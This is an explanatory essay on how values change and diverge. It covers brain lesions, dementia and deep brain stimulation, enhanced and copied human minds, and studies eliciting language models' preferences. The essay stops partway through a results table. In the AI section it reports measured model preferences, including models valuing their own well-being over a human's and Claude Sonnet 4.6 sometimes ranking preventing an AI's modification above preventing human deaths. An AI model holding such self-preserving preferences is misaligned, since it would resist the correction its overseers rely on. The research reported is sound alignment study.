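Suppose a man with this disease starts stealing from a neighbour's shop. He may no longer care that the shopkeeper loses money. Or he may still care, but no longer feel uneasy when he steals. Or he may feel uneasy and be unable to stop himself. His behaviour could look the same in all three cases, but he has clearly lost a value only in the first.

Several tests help to separate these possibilities:

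- Questions like those Mendez and colleagues asked show whether he knows that people consider theft wrong. They don't show whether he cares, just as a tourist can know that a country forbids alcohol without minding if anyone drinks.
- Sensors on the skin show whether his body reacts to pictures of people suffering.
- In a *Go/No-Go* test he has to respond to one signal and hold back at another, which measures control of impulses.

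The best test of the value itself would be a choice in which he has to give something up and has plenty of time to think. Crockett's experiment, in which people gave up money to spare a stranger from electric shocks, is a good model. It would also help to know what precautions he takes. If he has lost only his self-control, he still cares about the neighbour and so has a reason to ask his wife to keep him out of the shop. If he no longer cares about the neighbour, he might ask her only because he wants to avoid prison.

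The patients with frontotemporal dementia did somewhat worse on the Go/No-Go test than those with Alzheimer's, scoring 1.7 against 2.2. But they had unlimited time to consider the footbridge dilemma, so poor impulse control is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Loss of feeling is a better explanation. Discover's *Sociopathic Dementia* describes another of Mendez's patients, a man in his sixties who had begun trying to molest children for the first time. He called his acts wrong and harmful, but said that at the time he hadn't felt he was causing harm. The case report *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* instead emphasises damage to the circuits that inhibit behaviour. One patient can have both problems, since the disease spreads through several parts of the brain.

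A lasting loss of feeling may be hard to distinguish from the loss of a value. If a man says that other people's pain matters but never gives up anything to prevent it, even after calm reflection, there is little reason to think that their pain still affects how he ranks outcomes.

### Lesions followed by crime

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature for people who had turned to crime after a brain lesion (an area of damage). They found 17 cases in which the timing was clear. Fifteen people had no history of crime before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes. The lesions did not all share a single location, and at least seven were entirely outside the region that Koenigs and colleagues studied and its immediate surroundings.

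Darby and colleagues therefore used *lesion network mapping*, which looks for regions that usually work with the damaged one. They used scans of healthy people at rest to find where activity rose and fell with activity at each lesion site. All 17 sites were linked in this way to the same regions, including the front of the temporal lobes. This pattern differed from that of 63 lesions that had caused four other disorders. The network overlapped with regions active when people make moral decisions, weigh rewards or think about what others believe, but not with those involved in empathy or self-control.

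Another 23 cases gave nearly the same map. Twenty of these were prisoners whose lesions doctors had found by chance, so it wasn't clear that the damage had come before the crimes.

Researchers now dispute lesion network mapping itself. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, point out that the method has produced very similar networks for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy. Their mathematical analysis suggests that any condition would eventually give almost the same map, according to The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*. The article also reports that one researcher, Siddiqi, once had similar doubts but became convinced that the results were real and has since co-authored more than 30 papers using the method. Darby and colleagues compared their map with other disorders,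 so the criticism may not fully apply to them. But when *The origins of evil* mapped the same 17 lesions using scans of people performing tasks, the individual maps overlapped only weakly.

The cases are also a biased sample, because doctors tend to write up a single case only when a lesion seems to have had an effect, as an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted in 2017. Most people with similar damage may never commit a crime. Michael Fox, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette article *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that they didn't yet know how well the network predicts crime. A clean record is also poor evidence of earlier character. A man with no convictions may have been cruel to his family for years, and the lesion may only have made him careless about who saw it.

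### Whether the patient is still the same person

Relatives know more about what a patient used to be like than court records show. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' husbands and wives. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and on other traits, such as creativity and humour. They also rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average rating was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

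Strohminger and Nichols combined this question with three similar ones and estimated the separate effect of each symptom. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 in how much the patient seemed to have become someone else. The effect of memory loss was close to zero. But among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimates were 0.52 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The estimate for memory loss wasn't statistically significant, but because the group was so small, this is only weak evidence that memory doesn't matter.

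The same relatives supplied both sets of ratings, which could exaggerate the link. A woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may describe him as less loyal because of that feeling, and a man who forgets his wedding anniversary may seem ungrateful. It is also unclear how literally to take the answers. *The moral self and moral duties* acknowledges that such studies can't completely separate judging that someone is a different person from judging that he is less like he was. The survey does show that families see moral change as a deep change in the person, but their sense of having lost someone doesn't measure how far his values have changed.

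### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen, 2016) puts the number of patients at more than 100,000 over 25 years. Doctors can turn the current down or off, so in principle they can compare the same person with and without it, which is impossible with a lesion.

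Some patients with Parkinson's have become hypersexual after deep brain stimulation, and others apathetic (Pugh, 2020, *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*). Nobody has established how often such changes occur or whether the stimulation causes them. Gilbert and others have questioned whether ethicists had enough evidence to claim that it changes personality. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) agreed that such claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert wanted could show whether stimulation caused the changes. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) found that the field lacked randomised trials.

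*Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports interviews in which a few patients and relatives described someone becoming impulsive, irritable or more selfish after deep brain stimulation. One caregiver said that a man who had never cried at films now did so straight away. Some of these changes faded within months and others remained. Some also exaggerated traits that had appeared earlier in the disease, so it is hard to know how much of the change the electrodes caused. Most were changes of mood or temper, which can occur without any change in what a person cares about.

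Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder may be intended to change behaviour. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that suppressing obsessive thoughts lets patients act more in line with their own desires. A woman who spends five hours a day washing her hands may not value washing at all. If deep brain stimulation frees her to spend that time with her children, her behaviour has changed greatly because she can now act on her values.

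### From damage to enhancement

Brain injuries show that some of what people care about depends on particular tissue, but they don't show what would happen if people had more of that tissue or a better version of it. A car needs a battery to start, but a second battery doesn't make it faster. A larger ventromedial prefrontal cortex might make someone more compassionate, or it might make no difference.

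Damage also tends to change people in a few familiar ways. Patients become colder or less restrained, or they pursue food, sex or other people's property with less regard for the consequences. Some people with frontotemporal dementia repeat rituals, which may look a little like counting sand, but a compulsion to repeat an act need not be a goal that someone plans for. These conditions seem to weaken some human motives and leave others with less competition. Engineers who added a new motive to a brain, or people who redesigned their own, wouldn't be limited to existing motives, so values could spread in directions that no patient has shown.

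Even so, losing a part can matter far more than a questionnaire suggests. The answers of Koenigs's six patients differed clearly from other people's in only 13 of the 50 scenarios. Judged from the other 37 alone, their moral values would have seemed ordinary, although most of the patients had little capacity for guilt or empathy. A test of an enhanced mind could likewise fail to detect that a value is missing if its questions never set that value against another.

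## How values might spread among enhanced and copied human minds

Nobody has made a person much cleverer than everyone else or copied a human brain into software, so claims about the values of such minds rest almost entirely on argument. Their values might diverge in three ways. Enhanced people could spend far longer than anyone has so far thinking about what matters, and they could alter their own motives. If they could also copy themselves, the kinds of mind that multiplied fastest would make up a growing share of the population.

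### Why people might agree less in future

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research group Forethought, doubt that people with far more time and intelligence would come to agree about what makes the future good. They don't think the agreement we see today is much evidence that people would.

People mostly agree about things like health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody is healthy and rich, someone who thinks only feelings matter may want to turn lives into unbroken bliss with hardly any wants left, but people who think a good life means getting what one wants may consider such lives close to worthless.

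People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, and the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Outside pressure seems to have changed what people believed as well as what they did. Enhanced people who didn't need to trade with outsiders, or fear them, would have less reason to keep their views acceptable to others.

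MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the spread of liberal and democratic ideas may have been one accidental wave of change, or a product of industrial economies and international trade, and that it need not continue under very different conditions. Despite this spread, it is doubtful that humanity's values are converging, since national averages in the World Values Survey have moved apart on questions such as homosexuality and obedience.

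### Reflection as a random walk

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close, whichever way each goes. If they walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. The essay also pictures reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of moral views, which would lead to very different distances than walking straight.

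Suppose each step is a metre long. Two people who walk in straight lines at right angles to each other are 14 metres apart after ten steps and 141 miles apart after each has walked 100 miles. If every step instead goes in a random direction, many steps cancel out, and each walker's average squared distance from the start equals the number of steps, *n*. Because the two walks are independent, the average squared distance between the walkers is 2*n*, so they are typically √(2*n*) metres apart. That is 4.5 metres after ten steps and about 570 metres after 100 miles.

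If reflection changes people's values in random directions, a hundred times as much reflection moves their values only ten times as far apart. To get much further apart, their values must keep moving in different directions, as they might if one person always trusted simple theories and the other always trusted her intuitions.

Now suppose that before each random step, a pull moves each walker 1% of the way towards the same fixed point. The pull is weak near that point and grows with distance until it balances the wandering. If *s* is a walker's average squared distance from the point, one step changes it to 0.99² × *s* + 1. *s* stops growing at about 50, so two independent walkers are typically about 10 metres apart. The table gives typical distances in metres. In the last column, the walkers start midway between two points 100 metres apart, and each is drawn to a different one.

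| Steps | No pull | Both drawn to the same point | Each drawn to a different point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 64.1 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 10.0 | 100.5 |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 10.0 | 100.5 |

After ten steps, it makes almost no difference whether the walkers share a pull or have none. People who have barely begun to reflect would look much the same in either case, so we can't tell from how close their values are now whether they share a pull. Members of the Dutch panel tended to move back towards the average, which fits a shared pull, but they lived in one country for 12 years and may simply have been under the same social pressures.

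### Whether anything pulls minds together

Moral realists can say that different minds would come to share values because they are responding to the same moral truth, just as we expect distant civilisations to agree about mathematics because they would be responding to the same structure. Carlsmith described the contrasting anti-realist view in a 2024 lecture at Stanford. On this view, reflection can improve a mind's values, but the values it ends up with depend on the ones it started with. For example, a person might ask whether she should care equally about people who live far away, while a mind that began by caring only about paperclips would ask whether an oddly bent piece of wire counts as a paperclip.

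MacAskill and Moorhouse think that moral realism makes people more likely to agree about what is right, but leaves it uncertain whether they will act on it. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices. Otherwise, they may learn these truths and ignore them, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity and don't.

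Without moral truth, reflection seems to leave too many questions open for people to agree. Suppose two people reflect for a thousand years and both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experience is best, including experiences no human has had. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such questions *free parameters*, settings that reflection may leave each person to choose. People who value several things must also decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The process of reflection has free parameters too, such as how far a person is willing to let an argument move her from her first opinions.

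They therefore find it less plausible than many people do that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. Shared human preferences look too weak to settle every free parameter in the same way, and anything in the world strong enough to do so would probably make AIs and aliens converge too. This argument depends on their view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If somewhat different futures could each achieve most of it, shared preferences might be enough.

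Many people may also refuse to adopt the views they would reach through reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see why your partner should matter more to you than a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would either see no sense in such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their reflective selves unpleasantly alien. Clever advisers might not change this, since people could pick advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. If most people stay close to their original values, reflection will spread out the values they act on much less than it could.

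### Whether people would be alien to one another

Arguments for the fragility of value usually concern AI, but their logic isn't limited to machines. In his 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith applied them to people. If extremal Goodhart makes slightly different goals diverge under extreme optimisation, it should do the same to the goals of two humans. He imagined making you and your mother superintelligent and letting each of you arrange a universe as you thought best. The argument implies that each universe might be worth no more to the other person than one full of paperclips.

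He compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have the same kind of brain, think in similar ways and write for the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty. The classical utilitarians might then split over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure.

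Carlsmith says that nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical hypothesis that people are similar enough for their values to converge if they reflect. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AI minds to be messy and have no clear goal, so that their behaviour will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith observes that human minds seem to fit this description too.

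People who follow the argument all the way end up trusting nobody. Reading a book or falling in love changes a person, so she couldn't trust even her future self to run the universe. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks the premises are questionable in many ways, and that many people with such power would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future pleasant to live in.

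He is also wary of the question, which supposes that one agent becomes dictator of everything within reach and optimises it as hard as possible. Hardly anyone could pass that test. People have always lived among others with different values, and checks and balances mostly spare them from finding out what those others would do as dictators. If a man wants to listen to noise music in his own backyard, his neighbours leave him alone, even if they are sure that other hobbies would be better for him.

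Values could differ widely without doing much harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such a bargain works less well when every group always wants more, or when one group makes threats to extort resources from another.

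Carlsmith warns that a balance of power isn't enough by itself. If one mind wants staples, another wants thumbtacks and neither cares about people, a stable peace between them doesn't help us. A reader of his essay disputed that adding agents with different values always makes us worse off. If it did, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The objection is fair for newcomers who trade and keep the peace, though the reader conceded that warlike ones could be different.

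### Changing oneself and protecting one's goals

People who could redesign themselves might change much more than reflection alone would allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some to stay basically human, others to enhance their bodies, and others to become software and then take on a million different forms. People who began almost alike could therefore end up very different.

However, agents have a strong reason to protect their present goals, because they judge any change by those goals, as Häggström's paperclip-maximiser does. Suppose a father is offered an implant that would double his memory but make him indifferent to his children. He would probably refuse, because the man he became wouldn't look after them. He might accept an implant that only improved his memory, since that would help him do what he already cares about. Minds that could choose their changes might drift less than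 ordinary people, whose values change without their consent.

However, protecting goals only stops values from drifting and doesn't bring them closer together. Two walkers who stopped after 100 random one-metre steps would typically stay about 14 metres apart. Similarly, two people who fixed their values after drifting apart would keep disagreeing, even if more reflection would have shown both of them the same truth.

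*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes some ways an emulation could protect its goals. The emulation could run a copy of itself only after checking several times that the copy was identical to the original. Before altering itself, it could also make a *safety pact*, giving someone it trusted the power to undo the alteration if the emulation became something it would not have approved of beforehand. It could even appoint a copy of itself to judge this. But an unenhanced copy may find it hard to tell whether a much cleverer mind has lost a value or understood something the copy can't.

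Bostrom doubted that such methods would be enough. New abilities could combine in unexpected ways, and ordinary learning and growing up can also change a person's character. Preventing all of this might require a completely static society, which he thought undesirable in itself.

A comment in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* emphasises another difficulty: the values in a large mind may not be easy to separate from its other parts. Someone who wanted only a better memory might then have to accept other changes too. For example, memory and moral judgement seem to depend on some of the same tissue, since hippocampal damage affects both.

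An agent also has no reason to protect some goals. A woman who cares about her garden won't agree to stop caring about it, but if she cares only about enjoying herself, she loses nothing by coming to enjoy something easier to get. Koene (2011) argues in *Embracing competitive developments* that some thinking beings will learn to modify their reward mechanisms to get more reward over time, and that humans have already begun to do so. He warns that minds with no fixed purpose may become nihilistic, and he expects competition to favour minds whose rewards are tied to survival.

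### Whether cleverer people have different values

A person might accept a boost to her intelligence believing it would leave her values unchanged. Researchers can't test that belief directly, but they can compare the values of people who differ in intelligence.

*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports two studies of 1,320 people in total, run after earlier research had given contradictory results. Participants took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, and answered a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire, which covers care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. People who scored higher on the tests gave all six less importance, according to GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less about moral values*.

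A larger study seems to contradict this. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, describes research on more than 15,000 Australian adults in which the more intelligent were more likely to endorse self-direction, benevolence and universalism, and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity.

The two results may be compatible. Suppose Ann rates care at 4.5 and authority at 3.5, while Bill rates them at 4.0 and 2.5. Bill's ratings are both lower, as in the British studies. But he gives care higher priority, because he rates it 0.75 points above his average, while Ann rates it only 0.5 above hers. Researchers often subtract each person's average when studying Schwartz's values, and if the Australian scores were adjusted this way, both patterns could hold in the same people. Clever people may also be less inclined to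 give high ratings, whatever they care about.

Intelligence may affect people differently depending on their background. In *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, Dawson used data on 24,140 people in the UK and found that more intelligent people were more likely to say that most people can be trusted. The link was about half as strong among people who had grown up disadvantaged, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit in half*. Trust is partly a belief about how other people behave, and someone from a rough neighbourhood may have good evidence that others are less trustworthy. The result still suggests that the same boost to intelligence could change two people by different amounts.

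All these studies compare different people at ordinary levels of ability. Clever people also tend to spend longer in education and meet other clever people, and either could affect their values. An implant might raise someone's ability without changing her schooling or her friends, or it might raise it far beyond the range anyone has studied. The studies also report averages, which don't show whether clever people's values differ more from one another than other people's do. Researchers would have to compare the spread of values at each level of ability to find out.

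### Competition among copies

Emulations could copy themselves in moments, so even small differences between them might soon matter a great deal. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, builds on the economist Robin Hanson's work on how such copying would affect wages. Suppose a skilled emulation earns $10 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour to rent. Employers will keep making copies, lowering wages and raising rents, until an emulation earns just enough to pay for its hardware. A lineage that does 5% more work per computer can then pay 5% more rent, which pushes rents above what its rivals can afford.

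A small advantage in copying also grows quickly. If one emulation in a million belongs to a lineage that makes 1% more copies than the others in every round, that lineage will make up half the population after about 1,390 rounds. If each round takes a day, this will take less than four years.

Shulman expected this competition to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims. A group could save one member's state when she was rested and working at her best. It would then run a fresh copy for each short job and delete that copy afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. Most people would refuse to work on these terms, but some might not mind. When a survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view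 that the person survives.

Deleting copies also limits how far their values drift apart. If each copy took ten random steps before deletion, two copies that started from the same saved state would typically be no more than about 4.5 metres apart, however long the group lasted. But the group would sometimes save a new state from a copy that had learned something useful, and every later copy would inherit any change in that copy's values. The group's values could therefore change a lot over time even if its members stayed nearly identical.

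Competition would give emulations reasons to risk changing their values. If altering their software made them more productive but might change what they cared about, a group that refused might be unable to pay for its hardware. Shulman thought this could eventually produce a population that earlier generations would have considered utterly worthless. Protecting one's goals would then not be enough to preserve them, because the minds that did so might disappear. The minds that survived could closely resemble one another and be very unlike us.

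Bostrom described two versions of such a future. In one, emulations hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, their talking and finally their decision-making, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work. Play, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive, or at least impress one another, but they might not help a mind that can prove its qualities by letting an auditor inspect it. Minds that kept such interests might die out, or survive with an ever smaller share of the world's resources.

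Bostrom argued that preventing new workaholic minds from arising wouldn't solve the problem, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure. He thought only a *singleton*, a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could reliably change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life. He wanted to weaken the belief that evolution naturally leads somewhere good. He predicted neither future, and saw no strong reason for or against assuming that competition would reward the wrong things.

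In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also studies competition among colonists in space. He assumes that after a million years technology has almost stopped improving and nearly everyone has equal access to it. In an earlier paper, he argued that colonists might evolve to use almost everything they found to expand faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

A colonist could expand as fast as possible without valuing expansion for its own sake. One who wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people could expand as fast as the others and start creating those people once there was nowhere left to go. The instructions for this would take up so little room on a spacecraft that they would barely slow it down. This works only for goals that can wait. A colonist who wanted to prevent suffering along the way would have to stop to do it, and might fall behind.

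This kind of selection favours patient people. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether they would gradually come to own most of the world, because they save more. Suppose two families each earn 5% a year on their wealth. One spends all of its earnings and the other saves half. After a century the savers are about 12 times as rich as the spenders, and after five centuries they are about 230,000 times as rich. People who care about others as much as themselves have a reason to save, so their values might come to dominate.

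But a family can save for any purpose, including building shrines to its founder. Patience affects when people use their resources, but it is weak evidence of what they will use them for. People might also divide up most of the available resources long before compound interest makes much difference.

Greater patience may not reflect a difference in values. In a model by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, people seem impatient because they can't forecast the future accurately. They act more patiently if they are more intelligent, know more about the subject or spend longer thinking about it. Enhanced minds might therefore all save more because they could forecast the future more accurately, but still want to spend their savings on very different things.

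## What measurements of AI language models show about their values

Language models are the first non-human systems whose stated values researchers can measure on a large scale. Researchers can't yet survey enhanced people or emulations, but they can ask a language model as many questions as they like. They can also ask it the same question ten times without it remembering its earlier answers, which isn't possible with human respondents. When researchers say that a model prefers one outcome to another, they usually mean only that it chooses the first more often, and they leave open whether it feels anything.

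### How researchers elicit preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models descriptions of two outcomes at a time, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". Many models tend to choose the first option, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A program picked the pairs likely to be most informative from the 124,750 possible with 500 outcomes.

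They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which goes back to work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. Every time an outcome appears in a question, its utility is a fresh random draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is therefore

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

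where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average.

Suppose the parrot has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.6, while property rights for AIs have a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 1, and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the language model should choose the parrot about 84 times in 100. If both spreads were twice as large, that would fall to about 69 times in 100.

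Researchers work in the other direction, estimating the means and spreads from the choices. One pair of outcomes isn't enough to determine them, because any means and spreads with the same ratio give 84%. A third outcome adds constraints. If a fire in a museum has a mean of −1.5 and a spread of 0.8, the language model should choose property rights over the fire 81% of the time and the parrot over the fire 98% of the time. If it usually chose the fire over the parrot, no means and spreads could fit all three results. Researchers can therefore test whether the preferences are coherent by fitting the means and spreads to some of the choices and using them to predict the others.

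### Coherence, convergence and preferences nobody intended

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. A *cycle* occurs when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better, and the researchers could estimate these utilities from a model's internal activity as it read about an outcome. On some free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

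They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. But a model that had only learned which outcomes people call good would also give consistent answers, especially if people saw some of the outcomes as much better than others. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the same method to ask GPT-5.1 about 144 teaching scenarios, and 99.78% of the triples he sampled contained no cycle. He had written three scenarios for each of 48 principles of good teaching, including one that followed the principle and one that broke it. A model that knew what teachers approve of could rank many of these scenarios consistently. Films are harder to rank in this way, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cycles in about 4% to 13% of triples, depending on the model.

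Autenrieth's results are more revealing where experts disagree. He asked 17 experts how an AI tutor should respond to a student under stress. Eight wanted it to recognise the stress and refer the student to a person, one wanted it to give emotional support directly, and eight thought both mattered, depending on the circumstances. On such matters, GPT-5.1 gave priority to responding to students' emotions rather than staying neutral.

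As models grew more capable, their utilities also became more alike, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is that developers train them on much the same text. Part of the increase could also come from more reliable measurement. Small models answer inconsistently, and measurement error makes two sets of scores look less alike, as in the dispute over Haidt's questionnaires. If two models' true utilities correlated at 0.9 and each measurement had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.45. With a reliability of 0.95, the observed correlation would be about 0.86, even though the models were no more similar.

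The models had some preferences that probably no developer wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had changed, but more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

Even a mild bias can produce the figure of ten lives to one. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, and fitted *a* and *b* separately for each country. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries and *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan. Since 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46, saving ten American lives has the same utility as saving one Japanese life. If the combined spread is 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68%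 of the time. The exchange rate is so large partly because the model's utility rises only slowly with the number of lives saved. This insensitivity to numbers would also be a serious fault, but it is different from despising Americans.

### Whether a single ranking describes a model

Mazeika and colleagues treated inconsistent answers as random variation around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose a third of its answers follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. These majority choices form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. The same thing can happen in an election. The researchers think it happens in language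 models because they learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values.

One study tested seven models with public weights on four tasks. In one task, based on the *Moral Machine* dilemmas, the models chose whom a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B's preferences formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

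Chawla and colleagues' main statistical test requires more than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses the parrot over property rights 84% of the time, and property rights over the fire 81% of the time, it should choose the parrot over the fire at least 84% of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule more than chance would explain, and Chawla and colleagues concluded that no single ranking with random noise could account for the results. That follows if the noise is the same for every outcome. But Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own spread, and an outcome with a very large spread can break the rule even if the model has a single ranking. The athlete example is harder for Mazeika and colleagues to explain, because in a Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, which makes a real cycle impossible.

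A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to use more than one ranking when asked which of two American cities had more people. Denver came 3rd of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. They acknowledge that nobody has checked their inferred rankings against what happens inside the models, and that related errors in a model's answers could look like separate rankings. The models they tested were also fairly small, while Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models.

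### Whether preferences hold from one setting to another

People usually give a model a task instead of asking about its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes the preferences a model states. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes in five settings: with no task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. In each setting, they asked about all 1,225 pairs of outcomes ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 votes per model.

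A model's overall ranking hardly changed from one setting to another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Most people would likewise rank winning a fortune above a nuclear war whatever they were writing. Rankings within a single category were less stable. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Category | Examples | Average correlation between two settings | Correlation between the two least similar settings |
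|---|---|---|---|
| World events | Nuclear war, a cure for Alzheimer's | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Power for AI | AI gains 100,000 chips or internet access | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | Receiving or owing sums up to $100 million | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| The model itself | Preventing its own shutdown | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Animals | Saving 100 cats or 100 bees | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Human lives | Preventing one death in each of seven regions | 0.88 | 0.71 |

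About 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog, and for none in the other three settings. A safety test that used only one of these settings could therefore have shown either a disturbing preference or nothing unusual.

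The relative sizes of the utilities changed even more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's mean utility by another's. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Exchange rates like Mazeika's compare numbers of lives instead, but small changes in utility can have large effects on them. In the example with American and Japanese lives, doubling the gap from 0.46 to 0.92 would raise the rate from 10:1 to 100:1.

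In a companion experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which had the more interesting culture. Changing the setting significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons between settings, while rewording the question did so in only 10% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the setting in both experiments, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. A capable model's choices may therefore be very consistent within one task but still change a good deal between tasks.

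A language model can behave differently in different settings without its values changing. A journalist who writes a sober article in the morning and an angry post at night may have the same values but be writing what each audience expects. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. We could look for evidence of the journalist's values in how he votes or where he gives his money. To find comparable evidence for a language model, we have to study what it does.

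### Whether preferences affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for something it prefers in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised.

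| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
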